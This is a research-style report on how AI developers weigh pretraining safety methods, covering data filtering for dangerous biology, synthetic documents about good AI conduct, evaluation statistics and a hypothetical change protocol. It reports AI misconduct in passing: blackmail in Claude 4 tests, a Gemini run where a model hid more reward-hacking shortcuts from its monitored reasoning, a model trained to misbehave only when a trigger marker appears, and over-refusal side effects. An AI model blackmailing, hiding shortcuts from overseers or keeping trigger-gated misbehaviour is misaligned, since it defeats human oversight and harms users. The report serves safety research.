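Staff time and the risk to the model's abilities are more serious. If five researchers who each cost $10,000 a week work for ten weeks on failed attempts, the developer has spent $500,000 before it has anything to use. The developer can afford this, but the researchers could have spent that time improving post-training. If the documents make the model less capable, the developer can return to the old base model only if it added the documents after finishing that model.

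### Could a model notice that the documents are fabricated?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post that describes itself as speculative, raises a different concern, that a very capable model might realize its developer invented these documents to influence it and come to mistrust the developer deeply. The method would then work well on today's models but fail on later ones in a way that is hard to detect.

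Models can already recognize such documents as synthetic. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to judge how artificial a sample of training documents looked. It rated most kinds as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that began with a warning saying so. Revising the documents made them look even more artificial to a Claude model. But models trained on the documents found them more realistic than the original model did.

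A model that recognized documents as synthetic would resent whoever wrote them only if it also remembered them in detail after training and concluded that they were a trick. It will also have read a great deal of other machine-written text, so it may have no reason to single these out. A developer could also tell the model that the stories are fiction meant to set a good example. Kutasov and colleagues got a clear improvement from stories that were obviously fictional, so the method doesn't always depend on the model believing what it reads. The objection is stronger for documents that pose as real news or research. Anthropic told the model that wrote its realistic documents not to invent facts about the world, which at least leaves fewer falsehoods to discover.

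## Which pretraining safety methods have frontier developers adopted, and why not others?

Frontier developers routinely remove personal data and sexual material from pretraining text. Some also remove dangerous knowledge, but they publish few details, and Anthropic has decided against relying on such filtering for chemical and biological weapons. The clearest case of adoption is synthetic document training, which Anthropic has used in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, though it adds the documents after pretraining. Developers mainly explain such choices by saying that filtering doesn't work well enough and that changes made late in training are easier to test.

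### What developers disclose about their data

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), the safety report it published with the model, describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data and classifiers that keep out harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. Privacy and child-protection laws give developers strong reasons to do this, and the model loses little that customers want. Removing virology data is a harder decision because some customers need a model that knows the subject.

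OpenAI has also filtered dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data for at least one released model. When it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it said it had reused filters it built for GPT-4o to remove harmful text, especially about hazardous biology. It didn't say how much text it removed.

Other companies were vaguer about filtering in 2025. Google wrote in its Gemini 2.5 technical report that it filters pretraining data under its strictest safety policies, but didn't list the subjects this covers. Meta mentioned data filtering for Llama 4 without explaining what it removed. Alibaba labeled more than 30 trillion tokens for Qwen3 by subject, educational value and safety, and used the labels to select text, but didn't define what it considered unsafe. DeepSeek described choosing text to improve mathematics, programming and language coverage in its V3 report (December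 2024), but didn't mention a filter for dangerous knowledge.

A company may filter more than it discloses, because data recipes are valuable secrets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were far below frontier scale, but they suggest that a developer that described its data in detail would help its competitors.

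### An open model without a filter for dangerous biology

Reflection, an American company, published much more about its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says in its introduction that the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, but the detailed section lists only the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material. Reflection plans to use separate filters for individual kinds of harm when training future models.

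The company worked hard to keep scientific text. It found that the usual quality filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the mathematics, science and code it had selected from the web, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all, so it built separate filters for these subjects. Science, mathematics and engineering text made up almost a quarter of the 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining.

Beam does well on questions about dangerous subjects. On 107 questions about practical virology, it chose exactly the right set of statements 52% of the time, compared with 21.1% for human experts. It tied for third among 13 open-weight models. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material, so the result doesn't show that Beam could help someone make a weapon.

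Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which in its framework means that the model adds no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release, but it gives a developer little reason to filter out dangerous biology. Beam received the rating without such a filter, and if every developer of open models compares its models with the others', none has a reason to be the first to filter.

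### Where synthetic documents are in use

Anthropic adopted synthetic documents after finding the kind of misconduct seen in the blackmail tests in Claude 4, the first model family whose conduct it assessed during training. It first tried training on situations similar to the tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

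For Opus 4.5 and every production model since, Anthropic has used a broader set of methods, including documents about Claude's constitution, better example conversations and more varied reinforcement learning. Because it introduced them together, the improvement in its released models doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

Anthropic did this before every doubt was settled. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. But Anthropic adds the documents to a finished base model, so the change is easy to undo. GRAM, which uses removable modules, can't be undone this way because it changes the model from the start of pretraining. Anthropic says it isn't sure it will ever use GRAM.

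OpenAI's researchers gave a similar reason for studying documents in midtraining, saying that late changes are "easier to derisk" than changes to pretraining and therefore more likely to be adopted. This is direct evidence that how risky a method seems to adopt influences whether researchers study it. The pattern may perpetuate itself, because if researchers avoid early methods that they expect colleagues to reject, nobody produces the evidence that might change those colleagues' minds.

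The public record looks like this:

| Developer | Filtering of dangerous knowledge | Documents about good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Doesn't rely on it for chemical and biological weapons | In production since Claude Opus 4.5, after pretraining |
| OpenAI | Used for gpt-oss | Research on a model similar to o4-mini |
| Google | Filters under its strictest policies, subjects not listed | Research on Gemini 3 Flash |
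| Meta | Unspecified filtering for Llama 4 | No use described |
| Alibaba | Safety labels for Qwen3, criteria not given | No use described |
| DeepSeek | None described for V3 | No use described |
| Reflection | Planned for future models | No use described |

### Anthropic's reasons for not relying on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X in 2026 that the main attraction of filtering is that a model without dangerous knowledge can't reveal it, even if someone tricks the model or steals its weights. But he said Anthropic had looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons and concluded that it wasn't the right fit.

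According to Wei, removing only text directly related to these weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. Removing more text gave mixed results. He thought further research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic wasn't sure that the reduction in risk would be worth that loss.

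Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic tried filtering data related to such research as well, but didn't consider the result sufficient protection. It prefers its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations according to written rules and which it can update when someone finds a new way around them.

He limited the argument to this kind of misuse. The balance could differ for subjects with few legitimate uses, or for research papers on how to control AI systems, which an uncooperative model might exploit.

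Kyle O'Brien, whose own experiments on filtering had gone well, welcomed the explanation but wanted the evidence behind it. He asked:

- how much dangerous knowledge the filter removed, and how much useful knowledge went with it;
- whether Anthropic used a simple list of banned terms or a filter with several steps;
- whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects;
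- whether it tried to repair any lost knowledge with further training on safe text;
- whether it measured the results with exam questions or with longer tasks written by experts;
- whether it ran all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

O'Brien's team found that replacing the removed documents with general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic did not replace the documents it removed, it may have overestimated how much filtering harms such knowledge. However, the O'Brien team's models were small and had no tools, so the results don't address Wei's point about online research.

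Another participant in the discussion argued that if a model can look up what the filter removed, the developer needs monitoring anyway, and that with good enough monitoring it doesn't need the filter. This assumes that monitoring rarely fails. A developer might reasonably want both if each stops some attacks that the other misses. Someone else said that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons material out of Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the danger level at which company policy requires stronger safeguards, but couldn't show conclusively that it had succeeded.

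Wei's account is credible because Anthropic tried filtering, had published favorable results from an earlier experiment, and had no obvious reason to give up a method that worked. But the account is a short post without numbers, so outsiders can't judge whether the company tested a good filter.

### One filtered model or two?

O'Brien also suggested a cheaper way to serve scientists than pretraining a second, unfiltered model for them. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered text, copy it after midtraining, train the copy on the text the filter removed, and offer that copy only to registered biologists.

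Beam's published figures allow a rough estimate of the compute required. Pretraining took less than four weeks on 6,144 chips, or at most about 4.1 million chip-hours. If a filter removed 8% of the text, training a copy of the model on the removed text would take about 330,000 chip-hours, much less than a second pretraining run.

But the developer would also have to post-train both versions. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7.1 million chip-hours, so repeating it would take more compute than repeating pretraining. The developer might avoid some of this extra training by transferring skills from one version to the other. Reflection did something similar when it trained one version of Beam for difficult tasks and another for safety, then trained a single model to imitate both. O'Brien's plan therefore looks feasible, but it would take more compute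 than the pretraining figures alone suggest.

### How developers test a change to pretraining

Reflection's report also shows how a change gets into a large training run. The company tests each proposed change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active weights (the ones the model uses for any given token). The final model has 23.4 billion. Reflection learned little from models with fewer than 500 million active weights.

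If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model's size, the computing needed grows with the square of that size. A proxy run with 6 billion active weights would then need about 7% as much computing as the final run, and one with 500 million about 0.05%. A developer can therefore try many changes on the small models but only a few on the largest.

On each step of the ladder, Reflection measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It first fits a curve to models trained with the existing recipe:

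loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is the computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants, with b negative so that the loss falls as computing rises. The company then calculates how much computing the old recipe would have needed to match the new one, and divides this by the amount the new recipe used. It calls this ratio compute efficiency.

Suppose the old recipe's loss is 2 × C^(−0.1) + 1, where C is the amount of computing. With 100 units, the old recipe gives a loss of 2.262 and a new recipe gives 2.255. To match this small improvement, the old recipe would need about 105.6 units, almost 6% more computing, so the new recipe's compute efficiency is 1.056.

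Reflection treats any difference within 5% as noise, because training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different results. A safety method that wasted 3% of the computing would therefore go unnoticed on the ladder. In a $200m pretraining run, it would waste $6m. The developer could detect the waste by repeating the test runs many times and averaging the results, but that would leave less computing for other ideas.

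The rule for accepting changes is probably a bigger obstacle to safety methods than the noise. Reflection accepts a change if it reliably improves compute efficiency and does not harm stability or later test results. A filter for dangerous biology usually won't help a model predict code or ordinary web text, so it would fail this test even if it did the model no harm. Reflection only requires new hardware and low-level software to leave the loss unchanged, which would be a more suitable standard for safety methods. It must also have exempted its filters for personal data and sexual material from the rule, or judged them in another way.

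Loss is useful because developers can predict it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Loss is therefore a poor guide to whether stories about well-behaved AI will improve an assistant's conduct.

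A proxy run can also mislead if its data repeats less often than the final run's. Beam trained on its science text about 2.1 times on average and its code 2.3 times, because there wasn't enough good text to fill the run. A small model trained on the same collection would go through everything only once. Reflection therefore gives each small model less text, so that the text repeats as often as in the final run. A developer testing a biology filter would need to do the same, since removing scarce science text means repeating the rest more often or using less valuable text instead.

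Reflection periodically combines many accepted changes and trains the next larger model with all of them. This shows whether the changes interfere with one another and whether the new base model causes problems in midtraining or post-training. Before the final run, the company freezes the software version and runs the final configuration at reduced scale to check the loss, speed and memory use. A designated employee tracks which changes go in.

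### Faults that the tests would miss

Some bad changes can be undone without repeating much training. Reflection saved a complete copy of Beam every 250 training steps, or about every 0.05% of the pretraining run. It watched for sudden jumps in the loss, and it could change the remaining data during a run without affecting what the model had already seen. If a batch of faulty documents made the loss jump, the company could go back to an earlier copy and resume training without them.

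A method that made the assistant slightly worse at chemistry or too ready to refuse would be harder to catch. If the developer noticed the problem only after the main reinforcement learning run, it would already have used up to 11 million chip-hours on a model like Beam.

Reflection's safety work shows why post-training is more convenient than pretraining for safety measures. The company repeatedly trained a safety version of its model, looked for prompts that made it behave badly, and added them to the next round of training. In the final round, reinforcement learning improved refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the previous stage, but made the model 10.5% less willing to answer harmless ones. Combining the safety version with the other version then reversed much of this loss. The company could measure the side effect and adjust the next stage without changing the base model.

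### Competition for the last part of training

Midtraining is short, and developers have many uses for it. Reflection midtrained Beam on 950 billion tokens, about 4% as many as it used in pretraining. In the main part of midtraining, 45% of the text was for coding, 30% for science and mathematics, and 15% for general knowledge, while 10% was good text repeated from pretraining. All of these improve abilities that customers pay for.

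Documents about good conduct would take up little of Beam's midtraining. The 340 million tokens OpenAI used would be less than 0.04% of it, and a 1% share would be 9.5 billion tokens. Testing is probably a greater constraint. Reflection tries each new source in a smaller training run, drawing half the text from that source and half from an established mixture. This works well for coding exercises, because the company can immediately see whether the model writes better programs. For safety documents, it would also need to post-train the test model, because OpenAI found that most of the benefit could disappear at that stage.

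### Do developers simply leave pretraining alone?

If developers avoided all changes to a working pretraining recipe, that would be enough to explain their neglect of safety methods. We can partly check whether they do with new data from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models on text from the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but thought developers urgently needed shared safety measures.

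In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures with a colleague at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a lower number means better predictions. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% after it.

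Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on perplexity, although almost three years separated them. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, but mostly through post-training. The lack of progress in pretraining suggests that it is hard to improve, even for a company with strong commercial reasons to do so.

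According to the pseudonymous forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the sudden change happened because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem and used two years of accumulated research in a model from around March 2026. An OpenAI executive had described that model in similar terms. If this is right, even changes that improve capability may wait a long time for a suitable pretraining run. gw also estimates that only five or six months passed between that model and GPT-6.2, which would mean developers now have more frequent chances to add something new.

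These figures don't prove that OpenAI changed its recipe quickly, because more chips and larger models also reduce the loss. Mowshowitz notes that there was little test text, and that OpenAI's models have divided text into tokens in different ways, which affects the score. Patel and Han's results are better evidence that recipes change, because they separated the effects of data from those of model design and computing. Between 2019 and 2025, developers of public datasets repeatedly changed their methods and gained a great deal from it. Developers change pretraining data when they expect this to make a model more capable.

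### What the EU asks about training data

Regulation could give developers another reason to filter, but so far European rules mainly concern documentation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Developers who sign it agree to record the types and sources of their data and how they selected it. They also agree to describe any methods they used to detect unsuitable sources, such as those containing illegal material, and to address bias.

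For the most capable models, the code also requires suitable measures against severe risks such as biological weapons. Its examples include filtering and cleaning the training data, screening a model's inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests. A developer can therefore meet this requirement with input and output classifiers alone if they reduce the risk enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

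The code leaves the choice of method to the developer, which is sensible while the evidence on filtering is mixed. But it doesn't require a company to publish how well its filter worked, or why it decided against using one, so it wouldn't have produced answers to most of O'Brien's questions.

### Fear, doubt and lack of reward

Fear of spoiling a training run explains when developers add a safety method better than it explains whether they add one. OpenAI's researchers gave this fear as a reason for studying midtraining, and Anthropic adopted documents that it could add to a finished base model while remaining unsure about GRAM. But fear is only part of the explanation, since developers routinely accept other changes to their data. They seem to worry most about changes whose side effects can't be detected by the usual tests, which were designed to measure capability.

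Anthropic most likely decided against filtering because it doubted that the method works. The company tried it, found that the effect was too small or that too much useful science was lost, and had an alternative that it could update within days, without waiting for the next pretraining run. If that explanation is right, its refusal was justified, although outsiders can't check the results. OpenAI had a similar reason to hold back from training on documents about good conduct, because its test of them was disappointing.

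Doubt about filtering is a less convincing reason not to adopt it when a developer could resolve that doubt with relatively little computing. For a model like Beam, a filtered proxy run with 6 billion active weights would take about 270,000 chip-hours, and the developer would already have an unfiltered model for comparison. O'Brien wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power. A frontier developer has enough, and may have done such a study without publishing it. If it hasn't, the most likely reason is that it expected more from other experiments.

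Lack of reward is consistent with that pattern and with the contrast with personal data and sexual material. Filters for those also alter the pretraining text and might remove something useful by mistake, yet developers routinely use them to meet legal and customer expectations. The comparison isn't perfect, since removing pornography weakens a model much less than removing virology. Anthropic's use of documents also fits this explanation, because the company adopted them after its own tests had revealed an embarrassing fault, blackmail, in a product it was selling.

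The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because people can run them without the developer's classifiers. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss, which suggests that it recognized this. Reflection did not filter dangerous biology out of Beam, even though it can't use Wei's main alternative. It may have doubted that the effects of filtering would survive fine-tuning, but its only stated reason for considering the release acceptable is that similar models are already available.

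## How could pretraining safety methods be made less risky to adopt?

A developer can reduce the risk of adopting a pretraining safety method by adding it late in training, keeping a copy of the model from before the change, and agreeing in advance which results would count as success. Developers and researchers have tried most of these precautions separately. Several resemble the quality-by-design tools used in drug manufacturing, but they work less well for AI, mainly because nobody can measure an AI assistant's behavior as reliably as manufacturers can measure the moisture in the granules used to make tablets.

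### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drug companies and AI developers worry about similar losses. Both have processes that work but that they only partly understand, and both may discover a fault only after spending most of the money. Cheap early tests and ways to undo a change should therefore help both.

A drug company may need the consent of regulators in dozens of countries to change how it makes a drug, whereas an AI developer mostly has to convince its own engineers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore change how it tests safety methods next month without filing anything with a regulator. It could also skip the tests when a release is late, and outsiders might never find out.

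A drug process may run for decades, so the evidence from validation stays useful for thousands of batches. AI developers' evidence goes out of date much sooner because they train new models often, and the next model will have different data, more weights and a new kind of post-training. A drug company can also make three validation batches in a row, while a developer trains each full-size model only once. Developers do have the advantage that every copy of a finished model is identical, whereas batches of tablets vary.

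The comparison is weakest on specifications. A drug company can specify that granules contain between 1.5% and 2.5% water, and any competent laboratory can check. There is no comparable measurement for whether a model deceives its users, and two reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer was deceptive. Regulators also approve a drug for stated uses, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so any test covers a tiny part of what the model will do.

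With those differences in mind, a developer could still borrow or adapt several tools:

| Tool | What it would be in training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measures | Fixed tests of harm and usefulness, with known error | Tried in research; no common standard |
| Tested ranges | Filter thresholds or shares of added documents that gave acceptable results | Tested in research; a proposal as standing permission |
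| Proxy runs at several sizes | Smaller models that show a trend | Routine for capability; tried for safety in research |
| Late insertion | Adding the method to a saved copy of the base model | In use at Anthropic |
| Measurement during training | Safety tests on unfinished models | Tried in research |
| Removable modules | Sensitive knowledge in parts that the developer can delete | Tried in research |
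| Change protocol | Pass marks and consequences set in advance | Proposal for pretraining safety methods |
| Outside funding | Grants or public computers that pay for pilots | Tried on a modest scale |

### Agreed measures of harm and usefulness

A developer may fear that a safety method will damage something nobody thought to check, or that its supporters will choose tests that make it look good. The safety and pretraining teams can reduce both fears by agreeing beforehand on what to measure and how accurate the measurements are.

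*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) describes how to test a set of safety questions before using them to look for changes in a model. (This Kaplan teaches at Stanford and is not Anthropic's chief science officer.) The method first compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then fine-tunes models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and varies the harmful share to find the smallest change the questions can detect. If a later comparison finds no change, the method also gives the largest change that could have gone unnoticed. With a few hundred questions, it could detect shifts of a few percentage points.

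In the experiments, which used two small open-weight models, harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Other kinds of behavior hardly changed, so a single average over all the safety questions would have hidden the effect. A developer should therefore set a separate pass mark for each kind of behavior it cares about.

One of the models could reason in writing before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice it trained on was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model's behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a developer that tests only the default setting could approve a model that behaves badly for those customers.

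Even good safety tests can mislead if they differ too much from the work a model will actually do. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which, after extra safety training, a model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. An agreed set of tests should include long tasks in which the model uses tools, although these are slower to run and harder to score.

### How small a loss can a test detect?

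Suppose a developer wants to know whether a safety method has reduced a model's general knowledge. It uses a test with 14,000 questions, about as many as MMLU has, and the ordinary model answers 53% of them correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample of all the questions one could have asked. The standard error, which shows how much the score typically varies because of that sampling, is:

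√(0.53 × 0.47 / 14,000) = 0.0042, or 0.42 percentage points

When the developer scores two models independently, the errors combine:

√(0.42² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.60 points

For 95% confidence, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, or about 1.2 points. A method that truly lowered the model's score by 1.2 points would reach that threshold only about half the time. For the developer to detect a loss 80% of the time, the true loss would have to be about 1.7 points.

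Most tests are much smaller than this one. On a 164-problem programming test where both models solve about 85%, the difference would have to be almost 8 points.

Tice and colleagues found a six-point drop on MMLU after adding their documents late. This is five times the limit, so the choice of questions can't explain it. Random variation between training runs might explain it, because the team ran each version only once. But that explanation is less likely because both late versions started from the same pretrained model as the ordinary one and lost the same six points.

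Paired scoring makes a test more sensitive without adding questions. The developer compares the two models question by question, rather than by total score, and looks only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Two versions of the same model get the same result on most questions. Suppose their results differ on 2,000 of the 14,000. If neither model is better, each should get about 1,000 of those right, and chance would typically shift the difference by √2,000, or about 45 questions. A difference of 88 questions, or 0.63 points, is then enough for 95% confidence, which is almost 50% smaller than the difference needed when comparing total scores.

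Asking about the same thing in several ways adds less information than asking about different things. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times as large as the one given by the formula that treats every question as independent. Tice and colleagues asked the model each safety question in eight formats. Their error bars show how much the results varied with the format, but not how much they would vary with other questions or other training runs.

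All these figures leave out the random variation between training runs. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With paired scoring and one run of each version, the limit is:

1.96 × √(0.32² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.5 points

The 0.32 is the paired standard error from the previous example. With six runs of each version, the limit falls to about 0.84 points. More questions can't replace repeated runs, because even with a million questions, one run of each version would leave the limit at about 1.4 points. Nobody will train a frontier model six times, so the developer has to repeat runs with a smaller model and assume that the variation between runs is similar for the large one.

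Running more tests also makes false alarms more likely. Even if a method does no harm, each test has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss. With 20 independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Blocking a method for any significant loss would therefore reject many harmless ones. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that rankings held up only after accounting for both pairing and the number of comparisons. Accounting for both is still unusual. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, two scores for the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

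### Tested ranges and proxy runs

For an AI developer, the equivalent of a design space would be a range of filter thresholds, or of proportions of added documents, within which the pretraining team could choose freely. This would reduce the fear that a small adjustment will require a new round of tests.

Rathi and Radford have already done something close to this for filtering. They trained models with 521 million weights on data from which they had removed 3% to 50% of all tokens, then measured how well each model predicted medical and biological text. A developer could use such results to decide how much performance on biology it is willing to lose, and set the range of filtering thresholds accordingly. It would also have to test combinations of thresholds and document shares, as with drying temperature and time.

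Saved checkpoints (copies of a model from partway through training) make such combinations cheaper to test. Suppose a developer wants to try each of three thresholds with each of three shares of documents, using models the size of those Tice and colleagues trained. Nine complete runs at about $40,000 each would cost $360,000. If the developer adds the documents only during midtraining, it can pretrain one model for each threshold and then midtrain three copies of each. Their midtraining was a tenth as long as pretraining, so the total would be about $140,000, not counting post-training.

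The range might not hold for a larger model, and the usual way to check is to do proxy runs at several sizes. If an effect stays similar or grows steadily with model size, the developer has some reason to expect it to continue. Researchers have done such runs for filtering and removable modules. The method is harder to use for conduct, because small models can't do the tasks in which misconduct matters. Even on medical exams, Rathi and Radford couldn't get useful results from their smaller models, because the unfiltered ones did too badly for filtering to make a visible difference.

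Geodesic Research, the nonprofit in Cambridge, England, behind the work by Tice and colleagues, has responded by giving up full pretraining runs. It now mostly applies its methods to Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model with 120 billion weights that it considers about as capable as o4-mini. In one such experiment, Edward James Young and coauthors midtrained a 120-billion-weight Nemotron model on documents about AIs that misbehave only when a special marker is present. The model learned to limit its misconduct mostly to cases where the marker was present. A capable existing model is probably a better proxy for how production models behave than a small one trained from scratch, but it can't be used to test methods that have to start early in pretraining.

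### Late insertion and removable modules

Adding a safety method late in training protects the pretrained model and allows a fairer comparison. If the developer trains one copy of a checkpoint with the method and another without it, both copies have the same earlier training, unlike models from separate pretraining runs. Frontier developers told Geodesic Research that changes to midtraining were easier for them to adopt than changes to pretraining.

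Returning to a saved checkpoint doesn't recover the post-training that the developer has already done on the faulty copy. A checkpoint also can't help much with filtering, because a model already trained on the virology papers has learned what is in them. And a developer that always waits until midtraining to apply a safety method gives up any benefit of starting early.

Removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues reduce a different risk, that filtering will permanently take away something customers need. But they add the risk of committing to an unfamiliar model structure.

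### Measuring safety during training

Developers monitor a model's loss throughout pretraining and could monitor its behavior too. If they noticed a problem halfway through, they could change the remaining data or stop before spending money on post-training. OpenAI has set up a team for this kind of work. According to the job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, the team's aims include finding out when unsafe behavior first appears and reducing risk "without waiting for full-scale training runs". The advertisement doesn't show how much progress the team has made.

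An unfinished model is hard to judge because post-training can change its behavior unexpectedly. Tice and colleagues tested their models at several points in training and found that one behaved better during midtraining even though they were adding documents about misbehaving AIs. The model trained on good examples got slightly worse in post-training. A developer who relies on results from partway through training could therefore stop a good run or continue a bad one.

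Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity. Kaplan did this with software from Nghiem and colleagues that tracks patterns associated with particular traits. In the model whose reasoning hid the effect of harmful advice, these measurements still changed steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. That makes them a promising early warning, although outsiders usually can't take them on a closed model.

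Any measurement becomes less trustworthy once training rewards a model for doing well on it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described an example from Google. In one training run, the company had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way of getting a good grade without properly doing the task. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. They concern a small run that did not contribute to any released model:

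| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was probably taking more shortcuts and writing about them less, so anyone who looked only at its reasoning would have concluded that it was becoming more honest in its work. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty most likely caused the drop in mentions. The figures don't show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, which might have increased anyway as training continued.

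Drug manufacturing has no close equivalent to this problem, because granules don't adapt to a moisture test, even if a company can cheat on one. A model can adapt to tests that influence its training, so a developer needs to keep some tests out of training entirely, including out of the examples it uses to write documents. It also needs to check important kinds of conduct in more than one way. In Google's case, comparing the solutions with the reasoning exposed the problem.

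### A protocol for adding 1% synthetic documents

A change protocol would combine several of these tools. Before seeing any results, the pretraining, post-training and safety teams would agree on the tests, the pass marks and what to do if the method passes or fails. This protects the pretraining team from enthusiasts who explain away bad results, and the safety team from colleagues who ask for another test after every good result. None of the developers discussed here has published such a protocol for a pretraining safety method, so the one below is hypothetical.

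Suppose a developer has a model like Reflection's Beam and wants to replace 1% of the midtraining text, or 9.5 billion tokens, with synthetic documents about good conduct. As a control, it prepares the same amount of synthetic text on ordinary subjects. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether a loss of ability came from the content of the documents or from training on more synthetic text.

The teams choose 1,000 agent tasks on which the ordinary model misbehaves about 20% of the time. Nobody may use these tasks to write documents or to train the model. The teams also choose ability tests and harmless requests, and agree to run all the tasks, tests and requests with reasoning both on and off.

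| Stage | What the developer does | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the tests | Scores an unchanged model twice and repeats some small ordinary runs | The tests can detect a 5-point fall in misconduct and a 1.5-point loss of ability | Improve the tests before training anything |
| 2. Small models | At two sizes, midtrains six copies with the documents and six with the control text, then post-trains them all | Misconduct falls by at least 5 points, and by no less at the larger size; a 1.5-point loss of ability can be ruled out; refusals of harmless requests rise by less than 1 point | Rewrite the documents and try once more |
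| 3. Full-size copies | Midtrains one copy with the documents and one without, then gives both a short version of post-training | Misconduct falls by at least 5 points; measured loss of ability is under 1.5 points | Continue with the ordinary copy |
| 4. Finished model | Completes post-training of the copy with the documents | The stage 3 marks, compared with the forecast for an ordinary model | Return to the ordinary copy, or delay the release |

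To pass the ability test in stage 2, a method must have a 95% confidence interval for the loss that lies entirely below 1.5 points. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, since a poor test would rarely detect one. If six runs of each version give a margin of error of 0.84 points, as in the earlier example, the measured loss can be at most 0.66 points. A method that does no harm would then pass about 94% of the time, and one that lowers ability by 1.5 points would pass 2.5% of the time.

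At full size, the developer can afford only one run of each version, so the limit rises back to about 1.5 points. Stage 3 therefore checks only for a result much worse than the small models predicted. It would catch a loss of three points about 97% of the time, but it can't confirm that the loss is small.

The stopping rule covers both a single run and the whole project. During full-size midtraining, the developer compares how well the two copies predict ordinary text at each checkpoint. If the copy trained with the documents is worse by more than the normal variation at three checkpoints in a row, the developer stops training that copy. If the documents fail stage 2 twice, the developer shelves the method until its next model. Without this limit, a bad method would eventually pass by luck. If it had a 2.5% chance of passing each time, it would have about a 12% chance of passing at least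 once in five attempts.

Documents that pass should also go into the next release by default, without another debate, and the pretraining team should be free to vary the documents' share of the data within the range it has tested. The approval should lapse when post-training changes substantially, because Baines and colleagues found that a small number of conflicting examples can override such documents.

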